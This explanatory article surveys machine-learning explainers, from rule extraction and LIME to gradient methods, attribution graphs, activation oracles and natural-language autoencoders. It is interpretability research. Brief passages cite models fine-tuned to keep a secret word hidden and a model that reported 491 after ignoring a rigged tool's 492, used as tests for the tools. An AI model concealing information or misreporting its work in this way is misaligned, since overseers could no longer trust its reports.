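# Model-specific and model-agnostic explainers: reading a model's internals or learning from its inputs and outputs

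## What is the difference between a model-specific and a model-agnostic explainer?

In machine learning, an explainer is a method, or a second model, used to explain why a trained model gave a particular output. The trained model, called the target model and written f, might be a decision tree that approves loans or a neural network that labels photographs. A model-specific explainer uses the target's internals, such as its weights or branching rules, so it works only on models that have those parts. A model-agnostic explainer needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any model, including one that runs on someone else's server.

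Researchers were building both kinds of explainer for small neural networks in the 1990s. The names came later, and people use them loosely, partly because the same two terms cover several questions with different answers.

### The basic terms

What an explainer can do depends on its access to the target model. Query access lets it only choose inputs and see the target's outputs. For this kind of access, Seldon's *White-box and black-box models*, a documentation page for the explainer library Alibi, describes the target as any function that takes an array of data and returns an array of predictions. Internal access lets an explainer read the target's structure, weights, gradients (how fast the output changes as an input changes) or activations (the intermediate numbers a neural network computes before its output).

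"Black box" has two meanings in this literature. Usually it means a model too complicated for a person to follow. Seldon's *Introduction* to Alibi points out that, for explainers, it means the method does not use the model's internals. A neural network is a black box in the first sense even if its owner can inspect every weight, but an explainer with access to those weights need not treat it as one in the second sense.

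For example, a target might decide loan applications using three yes/no features: stable income (x1), low debts (x2) and a co-signer (x3). It outputs 1 (approve) when x1 and x2 are both present and 0 otherwise, ignoring x3. A global explanation covers the target's behaviour over all inputs, which here is "1 if x1 and x2". A local explanation covers a single output. For the input (0, 1, 1), it could be "0 because x1 is absent". Feature attribution is a common form of local explanation that gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output. For (1, 1, 1), an attribution might credit x1 and x2 with 0.5 each and x3 with 0.

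A surrogate is a simpler model, g, that someone fits to reproduce the target's outputs and then reads as an explanation. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that engineers instead use the word for a fast emulator of a slow simulation, and that this emulator is often as opaque as the simulation it replaces.

Fidelity is how closely g's outputs match f's on a stated set of inputs. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, compute it the same way as accuracy, with the target's predictions in place of the true answers. Fidelity can vary a good deal with the choice of inputs. A surrogate that outputs 1 whenever x1 is present agrees with the three-feature model on six of the eight inputs, but on all four where x2 is present.

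Faithfulness is whether an explanation reports what actually produced the output. The US standards agency NIST calls this explanation accuracy, in a report that Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) quote in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An explanation can have perfect fidelity without being faithful. The rule "1 if x1 and x2" matches every output of a tree that tests x1 and then x2, and of a network that adds x1 and x2 and checks whether the sum exceeds 1.5, but it does not show which computation produced them.

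### Where the distinction comes from

Guidotti and colleagues describe a procedure they call reverse engineering, in which someone queries the target model with many inputs, records the outputs, and trains a comprehensible model on the resulting pairs. They call an approach generalizable if it uses only this procedure, and not generalizable if it also exploits internal peculiarities of the target. Their example of a approach that is not generalizable is a method for random forests (large collections of decision trees that vote). The method relies on a measure of distance between trees, so it can't be used on a neural network, which contains no trees. *Model-Specific vs Model-Agnostic Explainers*, by Pratesi and Guidotti in the handbook of TAILOR (a European research network on trustworthy AI), repeats the example and treats "generalizable" and "model-agnostic" as synonyms.

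Under this definition, an explainer's type depends on what its procedure uses, even if its inventors had a particular kind of model in mind. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1995) introduced TREPAN, a program that explains a neural network by querying it and growing a decision tree. This procedure doesn't require the model to be a neural network, so Guidotti and colleagues mark TREPAN and three later tree-growing methods for neural networks as usable on any model.

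TREPAN belongs to a line of research called rule extraction, which aimed to turn a trained neural network into if-then rules that a person could read. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first such method to 1988 and found a surge of papers in the 1990s, followed by a decline and a recent revival. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed a taxonomy with five criteria. One of them, translucency, concerns how far a method looks into the network, and the modern distinction between model-specific and model-agnostic explainers developed from it.

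Decompositional methods extract rules at every hidden and output unit and then chain the rules together. Suppose the three-feature model is a single unit with weights of 1, 1 and 0 and a threshold of 1.5. A decompositional method searches for combinations of inputs that push the unit over its threshold. x1 and x2 together contribute 2, but each alone contributes only 1, so the rule is "if x1 and x2, then 1". A pedagogical method runs the model on all eight inputs and learns the same rule from the input-output pairs, without using the weights. Eclectic methods fall between the two, examining the units but writing rules straight from inputs to outputs. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) accordingly presents translucency as a spectrum.

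Andrews and colleagues had a separate criterion, portability, for how well a method carries over to other networks and training regimes. El Mekkaoui and colleagues liken both translucency and portability to the current distinction between model-specific and model-agnostic. If they are right, the current terms combine how much of a model's internals a method reads with how many models it works on, which the older taxonomy treated separately. The two are usually related, because a method that doesn't read a model's internals isn't tied to one kind of model.

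The vocabulary then spread beyond simple neural networks. Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998), in *Truth will come to light*, extended the taxonomy to recurrent networks and to explanations other than rules. Martens, Baesens and colleagues (2007), in *Comprehensible credit scoring models using rule extraction from support vector machines*, reviewed methods for support vector machines, a different kind of classifier, because credit scoring and medical diagnosis need models that are both accurate and comprehensible. Guidotti and colleagues cite this paper when they equate "generalizable" with "pedagogical" and "not generalizable" with "decompositional".

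### The 2016 case for treating every model as a black box

In the short position paper *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue for model-agnostic explainers. Their main opponents were people who wanted to replace neural networks with short rule lists or small trees, which need no separate explainer, rather than people who read the networks' internals.

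If the explanation comes from outside the model, the builder can use whatever model is most accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of sentiment analysis (deciding whether a sentence is favourable), where the vocabulary is too large for a list of rules to be both short and accurate. The user can also choose the form of the explanation afterwards, and change it without changing the model. This is useful because people's needs vary widely. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one case in which 41 rules were considered overwhelming and another in which a patient user analysed 29,050. The explanation also doesn't have to use the model's own features. Many text models use embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent words but mean nothing to a reader, and an outside explainer can report on the words instead.

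Probably the best argument for model-agnostic explainers is that a team choosing between two models can explain both in the same terms. Ribeiro and colleagues took the sentence "This is not bad." and two sentiment classifiers, one a logistic regression over single words and the other an LSTM (a neural network that processes text in sequence) over sentence embeddings. For each classifier, they drew the same kind of bar chart, with a weight for every word. In the LSTM's chart, "not" and "bad" both have positive weights, because only the two together make the sentence favourable. This is the same situation as in the three-feature model, with "not" as x1 and "bad" as x2. The chart format is limited here because two separate weights can't show that the effect depends on both words being present.

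These arguments count less against model-specific explainers than against interpretable models. Someone who explains neural networks through their gradients can still build any neural network and choose among several explanation formats. But they cannot replace the network with a random forest and keep the same explainer, or use that explainer to compare the two. Whether that is a real loss depends on how often the model changes. Ribeiro and colleagues say that switching models is not uncommon, and that users may need retraining whenever a switch changes the style of explanation.

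The same three authors went further in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced the explainer LIME. There the preference becomes a requirement: an explainer should be able to explain any model. (They describe LIME's surrogates as "locally faithful". The property they have in mind is a match in outputs near one input, which is fidelity over a small region and not faithfulness.)

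In their position paper, Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to the model-agnostic approach. A complex target model may be impossible to understand as a whole from outside, and local explanations may contradict one another, because a flexible model can use a feature differently depending on the other features. This happens even in the three-feature model, where adding x1 flips the output at (0, 1, 0) but not at (0, 0, 0). Both local findings are correct, but a reader who has only one of them will misjudge x1. Ribeiro and colleagues also concede that some settings require exact explanations for legal or ethical reasons, and that users' corrections are easier to build into a model whose workings are open.

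Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, point out that for decision trees and some other models, a method that reads the structure can efficiently find a set of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever the values of the remaining features. For the input (1, 1, 0), that set is x1 and x2. A method that can only query the model, and assumes nothing about it, has to try every combination of the remaining features to get the same guarantee. Here that takes two queries, but with 30 remaining yes/no features it takes more than a billion. Koriche and colleagues say that most agnostic methods don't guarantee the quality of their explanations and in practice often return incorrect ones. Their own agnostic method gives only a bound on the error that holds with high probability.

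### Reading internals and fitting a model are separate questions

A model-agnostic explainer doesn't use the target model's internals, but it doesn't have to fit a second model either. Accounts of model-agnostic explanation often include fitting one as a condition. Pratesi and Guidotti write of an "interpretable model approximating the black box behavior", and Koriche and colleagues write that agnostic techniques "seek a surrogate". Ribeiro and colleagues allow for more options, which are learning an interpretable model from the target's predictions, perturbing inputs (changing or removing parts of them) to see how the target's output changes, or doing both. Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives a recipe for agnostic methods that involves no second model: sampling data, altering it, collecting the target's predictions, and aggregating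 the results.

Two questions therefore apply to any explainer, and all four combinations of answers exist.

| | Fits no separate model | Fits a separate model |
|---|---|---|
| **Reads the target's internals** | The decision path of a tree: the chain of tests that led to one output | A network trained to describe another network's activations |
| **Uses inputs and outputs only** | Permutation importance: how much the error grows when one feature's values are shuffled | LIME: a simple model fitted to the target's outputs around one input |

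Permutation importance is the case that the loose definitions leave out. If the data are all eight inputs of the three-feature model and its outputs are all correct, the error starts at zero. Shuffling the x1 column changes x1 in half of the rows, on average. A change affects the output only where x2 is present, which is also half of the rows, so the error rises to one in four on average. Shuffling x2 has the same effect, and shuffling x3 has none. The calculation uses the target's predictions and the true answers but no g, so there is no fidelity to measure.

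Explainers that both read a model's internals and fit a model of their own existed before networks that describe activations. Guidotti and colleagues describe a 1998 method that measures how much the trees in a forest differ, clusters them, and presents a typical tree from each cluster. The method needs access to the trees, and it produces a smaller model that stands in for the forest.

Whether the explainer fits a model of its own gets less attention than the other question, and it deserves more. A fitted model can be wrong about the target even when the outputs it was fitted to were all recorded correctly, and access to the target's internals does not remove that risk. For justifying individual decisions, Molnar trusts methods that display the target's raw predictions, such as a plot of how the output changes as one feature changes. He is warier of LIME and of attributions that use Shapley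 values (a feature's average effect on the output over all orders in which features can be added), because these are themselves "a kind of 'model'" on top of the one being explained.

### Cases on the border

Gradient methods are the hardest to classify as specific or agnostic. Any differentiable model has gradients, such as a neural network or a logistic regression, so a gradient method applies to far more models than one that needs trees. It still doesn't work on every model, because a decision tree's output changes in jumps. Guidotti and colleagues list one gradient method as agnostic and another, integrated gradients, as specific to deep neural networks.

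The method they list as agnostic, from *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009), is two methods. Baehrens and colleagues define the explanation of a prediction as the gradient of the predicted probability at that input. If the target has a smooth probability function, they derive the gradient from the target's own formula, without fitting another model. If the target gives only labels, they fit a second classifier to those labels, tune it to disagree with the target as rarely as possible, and take its gradient, without reading the target's internals. They used the second method on a classifier that sorts iris flowers by comparing each with its four nearest neighbours and has no useful gradient of its own.

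Alibi's *Algorithm overview* labels some of its methods "black-box but assume model is differentiable", which falls between the two categories. It seems cleaner to count taking a gradient from the target model as internal access, and to call the explainer model-specific even though it works on an unusually wide range of models. An explainer with only query access can often approximate the same gradient by changing each feature slightly in turn and observing the output, and that explainer is model-agnostic. The label therefore depends on the procedure rather than the quantity it computes. Molnar gives another example with Shapley values, which people normally class as model-agnostic. In a linear regression, multiplying each feature's value by its coefficient and subtracting the average effect gives the Shapley values, but this calculation reads the coefficients directly from the model.

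Gradients can also differ between targets that give the same outputs on the inputs of interest. The product of x1 and x2 agrees with the threshold unit on all eight yes/no inputs. At (1, 1, 0), the gradient of the product is (1, 1, 0), but the gradient of the threshold unit is zero because the unit is flat everywhere except at its jump.

Output probabilities are a milder problem, though sources classify them differently. Casper and colleagues class sampling probabilities, along with activations, as grey-box access, meaning a limited view of a system's inner workings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing, treats access to log-probabilities as a separate type. Seldon lets whoever wraps the model expose either a classifier's labels or its probabilities. In practice, probabilities count as outputs if the target's interface returns them, but having them changes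 what an explainer can find. For example, a lender's model might approve anyone who scores above 0.5, and an applicant might score 0.95 with a co-signer and 0.80 without. The applicant is approved either way, so the co-signer's effect shows up in the probabilities but not in the labels. An explainer that requires probabilities will also fail on a target that returns only labels, so it "works for any model" only if the model's interface returns probabilities.

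Training data fall outside both kinds of access. Casper and colleagues put them in a category called outside-the-box, together with source code and documentation, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that even white-box access typically leaves them out. Yet many explainers that don't read the model's weights need training data. Alibi's table of methods lists whether each explainer requires a training set. Anchors, which searches for a few feature values that almost always keep the output the same, requires one for tabular data. Guidotti and colleagues observe that the original training data are generally unknown in real life, but that most of the methods in their survey use them anyway. Someone with only query access can't use a method that needs the training data, even if the method is model-agnostic.

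Guidotti and colleagues also raise the case of a user who cannot query the model and has only a fixed file of its past decisions, but they set it aside because they found too little published on it. Explaining the model is harder for this user than for one who can query it. Suppose the file for the three-feature model contains no input with x1 present and x2 absent. Then the rules "1 if x1 and x2" and "1 if x1" fit every record equally well. Querying either missing input, (1, 0, 0) or (1, 0, 1), would distinguish the two rules, but this user cannot do that.

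## How do explainers that read a model's internals work?

Someone with internal access to the three-feature model doesn't need the missing records, because they can read the rule "1 if x1 and x2" in the model itself. For a model that small, reading the rule is enough to explain it. A network with billions of weights has no such rule to read, so an explainer must condense its numbers into something shorter, and even explainers with full access still make mistakes in this step.

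### Linear models and trees

A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results: f(x) = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … The explainer reads off the coefficients. For one prediction, a feature contributes its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. If a lender's score gives 40 points for a stable income and half of all applicants have one, an applicant who has it gets 40 × (1 − 0.5) = 20 points more than average from that feature. A coefficient depends on the feature's units, so income in thousands of dollars has a coefficient a thousand times larger than income in dollars.

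The coefficients describe the model exactly, but they can mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) simulated a health outcome that depended only on age and body mass index, then fitted a linear logistic regression that could also use other features. As they made the effect of body mass index less linear, the regression put more weight on features that did not affect the outcome. An explainer that reported those weights would describe the regression correctly but give a false picture of what affected the patients' health.

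The chain of tests on a single decision tree's decision path already serves as a local explanation of its prediction. But a model with 1,000 trees has 1,000 paths for every prediction, which is too many for anyone to use. An unpublished heuristic by Saabas turns the paths into feature attributions. Each node has an average output over the inputs that reach it. The heuristic follows the path from the root and credits each change in that average to the feature just tested. For a model with many trees, it combines the credits across trees.

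Suppose all eight inputs of the three-feature model are equally likely, and a tree tests x1 and then x2. Two of the eight inputs give 1, so the average at the root is 0.25. For the input (1, 1, 0), finding x1 present moves the average to 0.5, and finding x2 present moves it to 1. The Saabas credit is therefore 0.25 for x1 and 0.5 for x2. If the tree tests x2 first instead, it gives the same output on every input, but x2 gets 0.25 and x1 gets 0.5.

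| Input | Credit if the tree tests x1 first | Credit if the tree tests x2 first |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | x1: +0.25, x2: +0.5 | x1: +0.5, x2: +0.25 |
| (0, 1, 0) | x1: −0.25, x2: 0 | x1: −0.5, x2: +0.25 |
| (0, 0, 0) | x1: −0.25, x2: 0 | x1: 0, x2: −0.25 |

The last row would matter most to an applicant. For someone with neither a stable income nor low debts, one tree's path shows income as the problem and the other's shows debts. Each path accurately records the tests its tree ran. But the credit a feature gets partly reflects the order of those tests, so it is a mistake to read it as a measure of how much the feature matters. Here x1 and x2 are equally good first splits, so the order could depend on how the software breaks ties.

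The distortion grows with depth. In a tree that requires ten equally likely yes/no features to be present, the first test gets a credit of 1/1,024 and the last gets 1/2. Lundberg and colleagues also showed that changing a model so that it clearly relies more on a feature can lower that feature's Saabas value. They trace the problem to using a single ordering of the features. Averaging the two orderings of the three-feature model gives x1 and x2 a credit of 0.375 each. Tree SHAP, their replacement for the heuristic, computes such averages exactly and quickly. So access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a sound explanation, even when the model is small enough to draw by hand.

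### Gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

In a typical neural network, most units take part in every prediction, so there is no single path to follow. The simplest explainer for such a network takes the gradient of the output with respect to each input feature. For an image classifier, this gives one number per pixel, and plotting the numbers as brightness produces a saliency map.

The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which can be close to zero even for a feature that decides the outcome. An example is a smooth version of the threshold unit, f(x) = σ(10(x1 + x2 − 1.5)), where σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At (1, 1, 0) the output is 0.993, and removing either x1 or x2 drops it to 0.007. Yet the gradient for each of these two features is only about 0.07, because the curve is nearly flat close to its top.

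Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, deals with this by collecting gradients along a whole route. The user picks a baseline input x′, such as a black image or an applicant with every feature absent. The method then moves in a straight line from x′ to the actual input x and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over a few dozen or a few hundred evenly spaced points. The attributions add up to the whole change in output, f(x) − f(x′). For the smooth unit at (1, 1, 0), with a baseline where every input is absent, x1 and x2 get about 0.497 each and x3 gets 0.

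Most points on that route are inputs that never occur, and the result depends on what the model does there. For example, the formulas x1·x2 and x1²·x2 agree on all eight yes/no inputs. For (1, 1, 0), integrated gradients gives x1 and x2 half the credit each under the first formula, but two thirds and one third under the second. The formulas differ only at fractional inputs, such as half a stable income. This is a milder fault than the one in the Saabas method, since the two formulas are different functions, but the difference has little relevance to a lender who only ever sees yes/no answers.

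Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, is for convolutional networks, the kind that scan an image for small patterns. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern appears. To explain why the network's score for "cat" is high, Grad-CAM takes the gradient of that score with respect to every cell of every feature map. It averages the gradients within each map k to get one weight, αₖ, and then combines the maps Aₖ:

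heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ·Aₖ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so only evidence in favour of "cat" remains. If one map is active over the whiskers with a weight of 0.6, and another over a dog's collar with a weight of −0.3, the heatmap highlights the whiskers and leaves out the collar. The program then stretches the heatmap to the size of the image. The result is blurry, because a 7 × 7 grid over an image 224 pixels wide has cells 32 pixels across. The heatmap also shows where the network found its evidence, but not what the evidence was. A bright patch over a cat's face could mean the network used the ears, the fur or a watermark.

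### What happened when researchers scrambled the weights

People judged early saliency maps largely by eye, and a map that outlined the object looked right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the maps. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which left nothing real to learn, and compared those maps with the originals.

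Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed. The maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals as it works backwards through the network, barely changed even when the later layers had random weights. They still outlined the bird or the dog, much as a simple edge detector would. The clean outline therefore reflected the photograph and was not evidence that the network was using the right part of it.

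Later work explained part of this result and weakened another part. Also in 2018, Nie, Zhang and Patel showed theoretically that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. In 2020, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found that several related methods with modified backward passes produce maps that hardly depend on the later layers. They showed mathematically that this happens because multiplying many matrices of the kind these methods use pushes the result towards a single fixed direction. Yona and Greenfeld, however, argued in 2021 that the choice of task confounded the original tests. Maps for a trained and a scrambled network may look alike because the object is the only thing in the picture worth highlighting. Binder and colleagues added in 2023 that randomising from the output end leaves the earlier layers' strong activations in place, which limits how much even a good explainer's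 map should change, and that uninformative noise scores very well on such tests.

The case against guided backpropagation has held up because a mechanism explains the flaw. The test has held up less well as a way to rank explainers, and passing it is only a minimum requirement. The argument has recurred with newer methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on neural networks' internals, notes that disputes over explaining language models by their attention (the weights that control which earlier words a model draws on) resemble those over saliency maps.

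### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A language model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might first work out "Texas" and then "Austin", or it might have memorised the link from Dallas to Austin. A saliency map over the words of the prompt would show little about the steps between the prompt and the answer, so we have to examine the intermediate computation to tell which happened.

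Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this list in two ways. Attention moves information between tokens, and a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each token. Individual MLP units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated concepts.

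Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, got around this by training a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to do the MLPs' work with more readable parts. Confusingly, the field calls these parts features too, although they are internal units and not inputs. At each layer ℓ, the transcoder reads the residual stream xℓ and computes how active each of its features is:

aℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc·xℓ)

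JumpReLU sets anything below a threshold to zero. Each feature can then write to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer, so the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is a sum over that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷℓ = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ)·aℓ′, for ℓ′ from 1 to ℓ

Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷℓ and the real MLP output, plus a penalty for having many features active. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token. People label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

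Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces a replacement model. By the definitions used so far, this is a surrogate, but it is fitted to the model's internals as well as read from them, and it is far larger than a surrogate tree. Its fidelity is modest. Ameisen and colleagues sampled prompts on which the 18-layer model was correct but less than 80% confident, and the best replacement model's top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50% of them. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku.

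To explain a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues therefore patch the replacement model for one prompt. They add an "error" term equal to the difference between each real MLP output and its estimate, and fix the attention patterns at the values the target computed. The patched model reproduces the target's output exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, notes that the match holds only for that input, since the errors are specific to it. The exact match is not evidence that the explanation is good, because even a terrible transcoder would match exactly once all its errors were added back.

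An attribution graph maps the patched model's computation on that prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the value aₛ·w(s→t), where aₛ is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection from s to t. With attention held fixed, the edges into a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes the graph, typically removing nine in ten nodes while reducing the explained behaviour by 20%.

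For the prompt "36+59=" in Haiku, the graph contained three main routes. One used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The other two estimated the size of the sum, one more precisely than the other, and combining all three gave 95. The graph is only a hypothesis about Haiku because it depicts the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested it by reversing the features for "ends in 6" inside Haiku itself. This disrupted the last-digit route but left the size estimates mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. They acknowledge that this interpretation has limits, because reversing the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same logic predicts.

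The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), reports a similar test on the Dallas prompt. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with features for California, Haiku's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence for an intermediate "Texas" step, and better evidence than any score of how closely the replacement model matches Haiku.

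The graphs leave a lot out. Error terms have edges going out but none coming in, so any influence that starts at one is unexplained. Researchers measure this gap with two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens through features. The completeness score is more lenient and gives partial credit for explaining the inputs to the most important nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) reports a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902 for an improved transcoder over 100 prompts, so nearly two fifths of the influence is still unexplained on the stricter measure. The graphs explain less on unusual prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues tried a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, and they could not trace where Haiku's refusal came from.

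Because attention is held fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks B as the correct option. The only interesting step, how the model knew that 1945 was correct, happens in the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases the graphs are essentially useless. The graphs also show only active features, so they miss cases where the model's behaviour depends on one feature having switched another off.

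Graphs can also contain steps that the target model never computed. Because a cross-layer transcoder feature can write to many later layers at once, it can replace a chain of steps with a direct link. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer found a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version collapsed them all into features at the first layer. The collapsed graph is shorter and easier to read, but possibly less faithful. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this on a small logical model whose true circuit was known. The transcoder matched the model's behaviour but rewrote its multi-step circuits as sums of single steps. The penalty on active features can encourage this, since the shortcut may need fewer of them.

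A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread makes a similar point with a one-layer model that computes absolute values from two units, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder can reproduce the model's outputs through a different mechanism.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how much this matters in real models by nudging the same feature in the patched replacement and in the target, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the two effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the discrepancies compounded over further layers. Transcoders also may not be the best available replacement. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes how well a substitute reconstructs each MLP's output from how well the whole model behaves with the substitutes installed. On the second measure, transcoders distorted the model's output probabilities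 substantially more than versions built from the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders did better than neurons, but they used a cruder neuron baseline that simply zeroed out the weakly active neurons.

### Networks that read activations

Attribution graphs take skill and hours to interpret. A second line of work trains a language model to describe another model's activations in English. Like a transcoder, this explainer is a fitted model with access to the other model's internals. Its descriptions are much easier to read, but they are also much more convincing than they should be.

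Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the target model and fine-tune it to answer questions about activations. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether the text has a positive tone. After the second layer, they add the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖·v/‖v‖

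The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the one already there, so the oracle can take activations from different layers. Training used about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions the target had received, some were yes/no questions about a text, and in the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

The hardest tests involved facts that appeared in no prompt. In one, researchers had fine-tuned models to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used internals. In another, models had learned made-up biographies, and the oracle received only activations from a sentence giving a person's name. It recovered details such as a favourite food about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. An oracle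 can often do well by text inversion, which means guessing the original text from the activations and answering from that. Here the text didn't contain the answer, so the oracle must have picked up something else from the activations. Across three secret-keeping tasks, though, it matched or beat the best method without internal access on only two. That method had the target model continue a line such as "The secret is".

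Karvonen and colleagues say that an oracle often guesses wrongly, gives no sign of its uncertainty, and shows nothing of the mechanism behind the target's behaviour. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training and still found frequent hallucinations. Their best remedy is to sample ten answers and keep one only if at least eight agree. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of the items with an answer. Asking the oracle how sure it is does not seem to be a substitute. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that an oracle's stated confidence reflects little of the uncertainty present in its own activations. If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, the concept may still be present in the activation, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes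 fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts.

Oracles need training questions with known answers, but nobody knows the full contents of an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training two networks. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a few paragraphs of text, z, and a reconstructor tries to recover h from the text alone. Training minimises the average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖², which rewards the verbaliser for text that helps the reconstructor. Both networks are first trained on summaries written by another model, because otherwise the verbaliser produces nonsense. By the end of training, the reconstructor accounts for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

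In one audit, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The verbaliser's text mentioned Russian well before the reply began, so the researchers looked for and found training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers. It's hard to think of a question to an oracle that would have led to this discovery.

However, nothing in the training rewards true statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The name was false but probably useful to the reconstructor, since it pointed towards the right topic. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how common this is. In four released autoencoders, the source text failed to support, or contradicted, more than 75% of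 the claims, and those claims made up over half of the words. Yet a second model, given only the explanations, could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The explanations therefore contain a lot of information about the text, even though a reader can't rely on their individual sentences.

The two teams disagree on whether more training increases the rate of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the rate stay roughly flat in Claude models. Lek and colleagues retrained the method on three open models and saw the rate rise as reconstruction improved. They could limit the rise by rewarding the verbaliser for narrowing the range of possible activations instead of for pinpointing a single one. The two studies used different models and judges, so both results may be right.

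Both teams could check claims only against the text that the target had read. A claim that the target is planning a rhyme or suspects it is being tested would count as unsupported even if it were true, yet users of these tools want such claims most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the verbaliser is itself a capable language model and could infer things that the activation doesn't contain, so they use its output to form hypotheses and test them some other way. In one case, Opus 4.6 reported 491 for a calculation when a rigged tool had returned 492. The verbaliser's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and ignored the tool. An attribution graph then showed that features for "ends in 91" were active on the original problem, before the tool had run, and influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

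## How does a separate model learn what the target does as a whole?

Transcoders and verbalisers learn from a target's activations. Someone with only query access has nothing but outputs to learn from, and can use them to fit a global surrogate, which imitates the target over the whole range of inputs. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs, such as past loan applications or invented ones.
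2. Run the target on each input and record its output.
3. Fit a readable model, such as a small decision tree, to these pairs.
4. Measure fidelity on fresh inputs that played no part in the fitting.
5. If the fidelity is high enough, read the surrogate as a description of the target.

The second step matters most because the surrogate learns from the target's outputs, not from the true answers. Suppose a lender's model turns down everyone from one postcode, including people who would have repaid. Testing the postcode would help a tree reproduce those decisions, even if it didn't help predict repayment. For the same reason, *Interpretation of black box models using tree-based surrogate models* (Loibl, 2023) warns that a surrogate supports conclusions only about the target, not about the process that produced the data.

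### Two measures of fidelity, and their baselines

For a target that outputs labels, the usual measure is label agreement, the share of n test inputs on which the surrogate and the target give the same label:

agreement = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a target that outputs numbers, the usual measure is R²:

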